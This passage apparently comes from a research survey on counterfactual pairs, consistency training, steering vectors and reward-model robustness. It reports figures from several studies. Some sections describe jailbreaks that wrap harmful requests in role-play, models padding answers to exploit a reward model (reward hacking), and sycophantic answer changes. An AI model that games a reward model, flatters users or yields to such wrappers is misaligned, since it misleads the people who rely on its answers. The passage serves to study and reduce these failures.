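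A description of one model's bias helps with a second model only if the second model has the same bias. The two versions of GPT-3 that Si and colleagues tested preferred different features after the same demonstrations, so it would be safer to measure the second model's reliance on the described feature first.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for biases without using hidden states. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect the target model's decision. For each feature, it edits applications to make two versions, one with the feature added and one with it removed. A statistical test then checks whether the target model accepts one version more often. Arcuschin and colleagues drop any feature that the target model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed,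 because they are looking for influences that its written reasoning leaves out.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. As with the accuracy gap, flips in opposite directions cancel in the 3.7-point figure, so religion may have changed more than 3.7% of decisions.

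The edited applications are label-preserving pairs if the feature should not affect the decision, and someone has to judge whether that is so. For example, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, which would be reasonable for some jobs. The search is also limited to features that the first language model generates. A method that starts from mistakes could in principle find a feature nobody would have guessed.

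*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative to naming the shortcut or showing counterexamples. The method edits the shortcut in the input and combines the model's predictions across the edited versions. The shortcut and its possible values must be known in advance, and the paper leaves automatic discovery to future work.

### Smaller gains on newer models

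Members of the same research group later repeated both uses on newer models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports these accuracies on HANS, in percent.

| Model | No demonstrations | Bias named | Ordinary demonstrations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 | 74.4 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
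| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 70.4 |

Naming the bias added between 0.1 and 2.0 points, and counterexamples added 0.5 to 1.1 points over ordinary demonstrations. Three random demonstrations from MNLI added 2.8 to 4.4 points without a search for biases. The biases persist. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, a sample of MNLI items with high word overlap. A third of the items were entailments, but the model labelled 43.1% of them "entailment".

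They also built a harder test in which five features all point towards entailment. Qwen3-235B scored 53.2%, or 54.8% when the bias was named. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 63.4%, even with extended reasoning. Some of these errors are debatable. In one item, the premise describes a constable named Alex and the hypothesis begins with "He". The official label is neutral because Alex could be a woman, but many readers would assume that "he" means Alex.

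The group has also moved from prompting to training. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompt can only suppress a bias because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. They use the 2024 method to find spurious features, then rewrite the training data so that each feature appears equally often with every answer. They had to leave out open-ended dialogue because the search needs questions with standard answers.

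### Warnings and examples in recent tests

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of warning a model with showing it examples. It tested 11 models for stereotypes, using questions that hint at a person's group. For example, one person has wrinkles, another has smooth skin, and the question is who was uncomfortable using a phone. When the text does not say, the correct answer is "unknown".

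The bias score for these questions is

(1 − share of "unknown" answers) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among the rest − 1).

The score is zero if the model always answers "unknown" or if its other answers show no leaning. Across the eight models with public weights, the average score was 0.31 with a plain prompt, 0.13 with a warning against stereotypes and 0.06 with five examples. The warning reduced the score by 90% in Qwen3-32B but by only 38% in Llama 3.1 8B. With five examples, the average score for questions about caste was still 0.23.

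It is unclear what the examples were compared against. According to the paper's main text, Vedula and colleagues added them to the warning, but the prompt printed in the appendix contains no warning. The warning also includes an instruction to answer "unknown" when the text is ambiguous, as does the template that worked so well for Llama-2 on UNQOVER.

A rough calculation suggests that the examples mostly taught the models when to answer "unknown". The share of such answers rose from 27% to 89%. Dividing each average score by the share of answers that picked a person gives a leaning toward the stereotype of 0.31/0.73 ≈ 0.42 with the plain prompt and 0.06/0.11 ≈ 0.55 with examples. When the models did pick a person, they seem to have followed the stereotype at least as often as before, perhaps because so many of the remaining answers were about caste. "Unknown" is the correct answer to these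 questions, but a film review always needs a label, so a model classifying reviews has to stop using genre.

Examples can also make models less resistant to bias. This happened with LLaMA models in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), although a LLaMA model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 61.0%.

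## Training or steering a model with pairs

Each pair in a prompt adds to the cost of every query. If a review is 300 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads), six pairs of reviews add 3,600 tokens to a 300-token question, so the model reads 13 times as much text. Only a limited number of pairs fit in a prompt, and they stop having an effect once they are removed. Training on the pairs happens once, can use thousands of them and keeps the prompt short. But it requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, and it can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

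### Fine-tuning on label-flipping pairs

Qiu, Wang and colleagues designed *PairCFR* to stop a model from relying only on the words that editors change.

A model with only two weights is enough to see the problem. Let *r* be the part of a review that the editor changes, +1 in a positive original and −1 in its negative edit, and let *u* be the part that stays the same. The model's probability of "positive" is *f* = σ(*w₁r* + *w₂u*), where σ turns any number into a probability. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, which for this pair is

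−log *f*(original) − log(1 − *f*(edit)).

The slope of the loss with respect to *w₂* is *u* × (*f*(original) + *f*(edit) − 1). If the model outputs 0.7 for the original and 0.3 for the edit, this slope is zero and training does not change *w₂*. The slope with respect to *w₁* is then −0.6, so training keeps raising *w₁*, the weight on the edited words.

PairCFR adds a second loss, which compares each text *i* with the others in its batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update of its weights:

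contrastive loss = −average over *p* of log [exp(*sᵢₚ*/*τ*) / (exp(*sᵢₚ*/*τ*) + Σ*ₙ* exp(*sᵢₙ*/*τ*))].

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two texts' internal representations, *p* is a text with the same label as *i*, and *n* runs over all texts with a different label, including *i*'s own edit. The temperature *τ* sets how sharply the loss separates same-label from different-label texts. The loss falls as texts with the same label become more alike and texts with different labels less alike. Only *i*'s own edit shares its unedited words, so the model can use those words to tell *i* from the other texts but not from the edit. The total loss is *λ* × contrastive loss + (1 − *λ*) × cross-entropy, with *λ* chosen by trial.

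The other texts also differ from *i* in genre, so the contrastive loss could teach the model the genre rule again. The main protection against this is that genre no longer predicts the label once every review in the collection is paired with its edited version.

Qiu and colleagues trained four small, older models on Kaushik and colleagues' data, either keeping each original in the same batch as its edits or shuffling them. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five inference test sets from outside SNLI.

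| Model | Shuffled, cross-entropy | Together, cross-entropy | Shuffled, both losses | Together, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.7 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| Sentence-BERT | 51.6 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| T5 | 63.7 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 65.0 |

Keeping the pairs together helped every model when training used both losses. With cross-entropy alone, pairing lowered T5's average, and most of RoBERTa's gain came from a single test set about negation. On sentiment, the full method scored about 1 to 2 points higher than training on shuffled pairs with cross-entropy.

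The gains come with lower accuracy on familiar data. RoBERTa trained on the same number of unedited examples scored 85.2% on SNLI and 64.7% on the outside tests, compared with 82.1% and 66.8% for PairCFR.

Leaving the neutral examples out of the contrastive loss raised BERT's outside average from 53.9% to 55.6%, probably because texts that merely fail to settle a question have little in common. T5's average rose from 58.6% with one edit per original to 64.5% with four. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, but size can't fully explain the gain, since 20,000 unedited examples gave only 61.2%.

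All these figures are accuracies. Qiu and colleagues did not edit one feature at a time to see whether the models relied on it less.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Label-preserving pairs suit a different kind of training, in which the model's response to one prompt in the pair becomes the training target for the other. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used this method on a model that changes its answer to agree with the user. If the user suggests answer B, the model often gives reasons for B without mentioning the suggestion.

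1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without any cue, and keep its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, chosen at random. The suggestion is therefore sometimes right, and the model can't succeed by always rejecting it.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the response from step 1 to the prompt from step 2.

Unlike Demir and colleagues' training, this method compares the model's responses to the two halves of a pair. The targets also vary from question to question, so the model can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

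Chua and colleagues trained the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such prompts, half with written reasoning and half without, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. A control model received the same amount of extra training on prompts without cues. They then tested both models on other tasks, with the training cue and with eight cues not used in training.

For most cues, the table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the wrong answer the cue pointed to, minus the percentage on which it chose that answer without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it gives the percentage of answers that changed.

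| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A demonstration repeats the question with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the demonstrations | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact about one answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A wrong answer already given in the model's name | 33 | 32 | 25 |
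| A bet's outcome, when the question is whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The effect of the training cue fell by 86%. The average across the eight new cues fell from 43% to 27%, a 37% reduction, though about 5 of those 16 points also appeared in the control. Training on users' suggestions more than halved the effect of the black squares, which are a spurious feature of the demonstrations, much like the exclamation marks in He's six reviews.

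Varying the training cue helped a lot. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and placed it at different points in the prompt. With a single wording, the average reduction on new cues was only 20%.

The training barely reduced the model's sensitivity to answer order. Two answers always appear in some order, so the method cannot build a pair in which one prompt lacks this cue. The training also did not make the model's answers more stable across paraphrases of the same question.

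Accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control did no better. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. The answers to these tasks depend on the user's words, which the model had apparently learned to discount.

### Newer models and other ways to train on the same pairs

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) repeated the suggested-answer experiment on Google's Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash (the May 2025 version, with reasoning switched off). They tried the original method and two alternatives on the same pairs.

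*Activation consistency training* works on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes inside each layer. It minimises the average squared distance between the activations on the prompt with the cue and the original model's activations on the clean prompt. It compares activations only on the text that both prompts share at the end.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Irpan and colleagues used the response to the clean prompt as the preferred one and the response to the prompt with the cue as the rejected one.

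The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| Model | No training | Same response | Same activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

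Training on the clean response helped all five models, though Gemini had little room to improve. DPO was best on the smallest model but made Gemini clearly worse than no training. Because Gemini already resisted most suggestions, its two responses to a pair probably contained the same answer in most cases, and DPO may have been rewarding accidental differences in wording.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the target responses. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on the responses that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier study, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own fresh responses, its accuracy was 89.1%.

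They then applied the method to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text such as a role-play so that the model will answer it. The clean half of each pair is the harmful request alone, which the model refuses. On one test set, training on the clean response cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one test, the share of these it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

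The choice of pairs may explain this. Every wrapped prompt in the training data had a refusal as its target, so the wrapper predicted refusal and became a new spurious feature. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with normal answers would reduce the problem, which is consistent with this explanation.

### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency training doesn't need correct labels, but its main weakness is that it can therefore reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, the model answers B on the clean prompt, and the randomly chosen suggestion is A. The training then teaches the model to resist the correct suggestion and keep answering B.

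This may not be rare. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 62.9% of Chua and colleagues' test questions without any cue. If the training questions were about as hard, more than a third of the targets were wrong.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when no jailbreak was added. This filter works when someone can recognise a good response, but it makes the method depend on human judgement.

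The method also cannot correct a model's reliance on a feature that both prompts in a pair contain. If a model labels a review negative because the film is horror, adding "I think this review is positive" to the prompt and training the model to ignore that sentence will only make the genre rule more stable. Correcting the rule would require a pair that varies the genre, and it would be wrong to train the model to copy its answer to the horror version.

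### Trained vectors in front of the prompt

*Prompt tuning* is a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and leaves all the model's weights unchanged. It places a few invented tokens in front of the prompt and adjusts only the lists of numbers that represent them. Ten tokens with 4,096 numbers each would give 40,960 numbers to adjust, while the model may have billions of weights.

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Amplifier*, use prompt tuning to reduce gender and race bias in a task where the model names the emotion in a sentence. Their method, ReBE, trains on 400 sentences about people who feel joy, anger, sadness or fear. It combines cross-entropy with a contrastive loss that treats two kinds of match differently:

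- Sentences with the same emotion but a different gender should have similar representations, as with "he feels happy" and "she feels happy".
- Sentences with different emotions but the same gender should have dissimilar ones, as with "he feels happy" and "he feels sad".

The two comparisons serve as label-preserving and label-flipping pairs. The pairs are only approximate because GPT-3.5 had paraphrased the sentences, and any two that meet the condition count as a match.

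Guo and colleagues compared ReBE with demonstrations chosen to counteract the bias, including a "counterfactual" set that presumably repeats sentences with the gender switched. The table gives results for OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022. The recall gap is the largest difference between the genders in how often the model recognises an emotion. The confusion gap is the largest difference between them in how often it mistakes one emotion for another. Both are averages over random draws of training data.

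| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Recall gap (points) | Confusion gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 81 | 18 | 20 |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | 77 | 15 | 15 |
| Random demonstrations with ReBE | 78 | 15 | 19 |
| Relevant and varied demonstrations | 87 | 14 | 14 |
| Relevant and varied demonstrations with ReBE | 87 | 12 | 12 |

With random demonstrations, ReBE was no better on average than the counterfactual prompt. Choosing better demonstrations reduced both gaps more than ReBE did, and adding ReBE to those demonstrations improved results by a further 2 points. The method doesn't save prompt space, because Guo and colleagues still used 18 demonstrations.

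A test with GPT-J shows why the contrastive loss has to be combined with cross-entropy. Trained on the contrastive loss alone, the model had an average recall gap of only 2 points, but its accuracy was 26%, about the same as guessing among four emotions. With cross-entropy alone, the gap was 13 points, compared with 14 with both losses. The contrastive loss seems to have helped mainly in the worst draws, where adding it reduced the gap from about 29 points to 22.

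### Steering with the average difference

Pairs can also change a model's behaviour without any training. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers added to the model's activations while it answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a common way to compute one from pairs.

Each pair consists of one question with two options, A and B, followed by one of the two letters. In the positive half, the letter belongs to the option that shows the desired behaviour, such as accepting correction, and in the negative half it belongs to the other. The vector is the average difference in activations at that letter:

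*v* = average of [*a*(question, positive letter) − *a*(question, negative letter)].

To steer the model, one adds *λv* to the activations at the end of a new prompt, where *λ* sets the strength. This adds no tokens to the prompt.

The two halves of a pair differ only in a letter, so the letter is the obvious feature that could correlate with the behaviour by accident. Suppose each difference is the sum of a behaviour part *b* and a letter part, which is +*l* if the positive option is A and −*l* if it is B. If A is positive in 70% of the pairs, the average difference is *b* + 0.4*l*, and steering with this vector pushes the model towards the letter A as well as the behaviour. If each letter is positive in half the pairs, the letter part cancels.

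Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in this way, but the letters still affected how well steering worked. They measured how much each vector raised the score of the positive letter relative to the negative one in 40 datasets. Steering worked better when the positive option was B on questions about accepting correction, and when it was A on questions about whether the model knows what it is. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", the vectors generally moved the model more easily towards "Yes". Unequal numbers of each answer in the pairs cannot explain these differences, so the effect of a vector must depend on the letter in some way that averaging does not remove.

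In several datasets the vector made the desired behaviour less likely on almost half of the inputs, even when its average effect was positive. The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and the same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models.

Averaging the differences between pairs is probably not the mistake. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The average recovers that vector. A common alternative, which uses the direction in which the differences vary most, fails in this case because the differences do not vary.

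Real differences vary from pair to pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and found it more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. Steering was also more reliable when the vector separated the activations of positive and negative examples well. One can check both properties using only the pairs, before steering the model. Braun also tried seven ways of wording the prompts, which produced vectors with different directions but similar overall performance. Rewording the pairs is therefore unlikely to make steering work for a behaviour that no single direction represents well.

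### Preference pairs that contain the shortcut

Developers already train most chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. These pairs isolate a feature only if someone designs them to. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues studied this problem in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. One of their spurious features was a date, which appeared in the preferred answers but not in the rejected ones.

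Suppose a model scores an answer as *s* = *a·c* + *b·d*, where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct, *d* is 1 if it contains a date, and both are otherwise 0. DPO's loss on a pair of answers depends only on the difference between their scores.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| correct, with date | wrong, no date | *a* + *b* |
| correct, no date | wrong, no date | *a* |
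| correct, no date | wrong, with date | *a* − *b* |

On the first kind of pair, *a* = 0 and *b* = 4 give the same loss as *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, so adding more pairs of this kind can't distinguish the two settings. The second kind requires some weight on correctness but doesn't limit *b*. Only the third kind, the counterexample, penalizes weight on the date.

Shuieh and colleagues trained three Llama 3 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on data where 10% or 90% of examples had a spurious pattern. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred answers alone, and with KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad and does not need pairs. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first with 10% and then with 90% spurious data.

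| Task and pattern in the preferred answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text: contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a text: contains a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions about a text: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Arithmetic: contains a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
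| Arithmetic: result between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

Dates and words barely changed accuracy under any method. Accuracy collapsed when nearly every preferred answer was "no answer", and supervised fine-tuning lost the most. DPO lost only 2.5 points in that case, but its accuracy was much lower to begin with.

The models may have relied on dates even though the changes for dates were small. Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy, not reliance, and a correct answer with a needless date added still counts as correct. They also trained no model on data without the pattern, so the table would not show any harm already done at 10%. Some dates were not spurious either. In one example, the question is when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the preferred answer has to include a date.

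Removing the shortcut requires choosing answers so that a date no longer predicts which one is preferred. Some pairs need a wrong answer with a date and a correct one without. Another option is to pair equally good answers that differ only in whether they include a date, and label them a tie.

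## Training reward models with pairs

A shortcut in preference data can do more harm in a reward model than in a chat model, because developers use the reward model's scores to train another model or select its answers. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for each extra paragraph. A chat model that can't solve a problem can still get 1 point by adding five paragraphs, so training it with this reward teaches it to pad its answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

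Most reward models learn from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO. The model gives each answer a score, and the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(*s₁* − *s₂*). Training raises this probability for the preferred answer, so the model can learn to reward any feature that is more common in preferred answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time; for technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

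### Naming the biases in advance

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). To test a feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared only the two rewrites, so GPT-4o's habits of phrasing appear in both halves of the pair. In one pair, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

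They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the version with the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of the judges.

Four reward models trained on Skywork preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They preferred lists 89.5% of the time, and people did about as often. Chat models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

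To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for lists and jargon.

The two answers in a training pair therefore differ in both quality and the named feature, as in the earlier pairs where only the wrong answer contained a date. The preferred answer again scores *a* − *b* higher, where *a* is the weight on quality and *b* the weight on the feature, so the loss keeps falling as *b* drops below zero. These pairs teach the model to penalise the feature, whereas ties between equally good answers would teach it to ignore the feature.

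The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

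Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy hardly changed on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

The evidence that training improved agreement with people is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The three judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions required technical knowledge. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, since the results before and after training come from the same pairs.

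The increases for lists and sycophancy could be due to chance, but one would expect them from pairs that penalise a feature. The reward models already favoured lists about as much as people did and favoured sycophancy less, so penalising both moved the models away from human preferences.

### Editing only what should matter

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid naming any spurious features. Their method, Crome, was developed mainly at Google DeepMind. A revised version of the paper with more tests appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

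Crome builds its training data in five steps.

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and lists five attributes that matter for that question.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer five times, making one attribute worse each time. It also rewrites the rejected answer five times, making one attribute better each time. The prompt tells it to leave everything else unchanged.
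3. A language model checks the rewrites. Each one that passes forms a pair with its original, and the better version gets the "preferred" label.
4. Crome attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
5. A reward model trained only on the original data judges the new pairs. Crome keeps a pair if that model's probability differs by more than 0.2 from the target, which is 1 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for a tie.

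The last step keeps the ties where the ordinary reward model scores one of two useless answers clearly higher than the other, which is where a spurious feature is most likely to be affecting the scores. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original set of 60,000 pairs.

In one example, the user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The original answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. The less accurate version claims instead that they "make the sky brighter", and the reward model learns to prefer the original.

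Other edits of the same answer change more than the intended attribute. The version meant to be less clear leaves out the explanation that the gases trap heat, so it is also shorter and less complete, but it still passed the check. Likewise, the more accurate version of the rejected answer is longer because it adds the missing explanation.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate a tie with two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher. Crome attaches both to a programmer's question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer helps the programmer, so the reward model should score them equally, even if one is longer or better organised.

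### A loss for ties

Let Δ be the difference between two answers' scores. For a pair with a preferred answer, the loss is the usual −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. For a tie, it is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The two are added together:

total loss = sum of preference losses + *λ* × sum of tie losses,

where *λ* sets the weight of the ties and equals 1 in the experiments. Both versions of the paper print a minus sign before *λ*. Taken literally, that would reward the model for scoring tied answers as differently as possible. It is presumably a misprint, because the text says that the term should bring Δ close to zero.

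When the two answers have equal scores, σ(0) = 0.5 and the tie loss is at its minimum, −log 0.5 = 0.69. When the scores differ by Δ = 2, the two probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and the loss is −½ (log 0.881 + log 0.119) = 1.13. The loss is the same at Δ = −2, so it doesn't depend on which answer scores higher.

The ties are meant to undo the side effects of the edits. Suppose the score is again *a·c* + *b·d*, where *c* is now how well the answer explains what the user asked and *d* is its length. An edit that adds a missing explanation raises both *c* and *d* by one unit, so Δ = *a* + *b*, and the model can reduce its loss by raising either weight. If the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, *c* is zero for both and Δ = *b*, so the tie loss is lowest at *b* = 0.

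But the model can satisfy these ties without ignoring length. Suppose the score is *m*(*a·c* + *b·d*), where *m* is 1 if the answer addresses the question and 0 if it doesn't. Then Δ = 0 for every tie, whatever the value of *b*, so the model can still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues describe the effect of the ties similarly, saying that bullet points should earn a reward only if the answer is relevant.

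Srivastava and colleagues also tried two kinds of tie in which both answers stay relevant. One pairs an answer with its paraphrase. The other rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. Either would rule out the loophole if the rewriting were perfect, but they found that the rewriting often changed the content or failed to match it exactly.

### Results against an earlier method

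The main comparison is with RRM, a 2024 method that also adds training pairs, including some in which a relevant answer beats an answer to a different question. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built from Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together and choose one.

| Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
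| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Safety accounts for almost 60% of the 5.3-point gain over RRM, and reasoning for another third. Some of the safety gain may come from better training data on safety. One of the prompts for making answers worse is labeled "Non-Safety", so safety questions probably had their own prompt.

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other base models and with reward models that score each answer separately. Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six combinations, but it did worse on Chat in five of them and on Chat-Hard in three, by up to 3.3 points. Only the Gemma-2-9B results are averages over several training runs.

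The gain was smaller on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, where Srivastava and colleagues report 63.6% for Crome and 62.0% for RRM. Crome gained more than 9 points on both factuality and safety but lost 5.6 on following precise instructions and 4.4 on mathematics.

reWordBench tests whether a model ignores spurious features more directly than RewardBench does. It alters RewardBench items in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as adding quotation marks, typing errors or a web address. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 such transformations, with an average lead of 9.1 points and a median of 5.6. The average is higher mainly because of three transformations that put a jailbreak prompt before a harmful request, where Crome led by 28 to 51 points.

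Crome lost 31.1 points on a transformation that appends the losing code to the winning code and vice versa. The appended code never runs, so the better program should still win. But a user might reasonably object to an answer that contains a second, wrong program.

On RewardBench, Crome beat RRM by 3.5 points with the edited pairs alone and by 5.4 when it also used ties with unrelated questions, so those ties accounted for about a third of the gain. Paraphrase ties and ties with matched content seem to have added nothing there, with gains over RRM of 3.3 and 3.4 points. On reWordBench, however, the ties with matched content did best, at 12.5 points above RRM. Perhaps ties between irrelevant answers don't teach a model to ignore changes to relevant ones, which is mostly what reWordBench tests.

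Srivastava and colleagues also looked at RewardBench items whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. RRM got 67.7% of these right and Crome got 83.2%. Crome may rely less on length, but many of these items could be safety questions, where the correct answer is often a short refusal. It would be more informative to compare each model's accuracy on these items with its accuracy on items whose correct answer is longer, or to run a test that changes only the length.

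Srivastava and colleagues tested whether Crome merely copies Gemini's judgement into a smaller model. They had Gemini judge the RewardBench pairs itself, and Crome's average was 2.9 points higher. When they used the weaker Gemma-3-27B to write the attributes and edits, Crome reached 85.2%, still ahead of RRM.

### What happens when another model uses the reward

A reward model's remaining flaws can matter more when it chooses among many answers, because there is a greater chance that one of them scores well due to those flaws. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write between 2 and 32 answers to each prompt in a safety test, and let the reward model pick the best.

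| Reward model | Harmful requests answered, best of 2 (%) | Best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 32.8 | 42.1 |
| RRM | 32.5 | 41.7 |
| Crome | 32.2 | 39.4 |

Crome's advantage grew with the number of candidates, but choosing from more candidates made the answers more harmful with all three reward models. Refusals of harmless requests fell, from 7.6% to 6.0% with Crome. The reward models apparently still give higher scores to answers that comply with a request, even when refusing would be right.

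For the 2026 version, the same group used the reward models to label a chat model's own answers, then trained that model on the labels with DPO. They included ODIN, a method by other researchers that targets length specifically and learns separate scores for length and quality. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons that each trained model won, as judged by a language model. The second column adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

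| Reward model | Wins (%) | Wins, adjusted for length (%) | Length compared with original pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 77.7 | 52.4 | – |
| ODIN | 38.5 | 41.5 | 48% shorter |
| RRM | 79.6 | 56.2 | 6% longer |
| Crome | 78.5 | 59.9 | 4% shorter |

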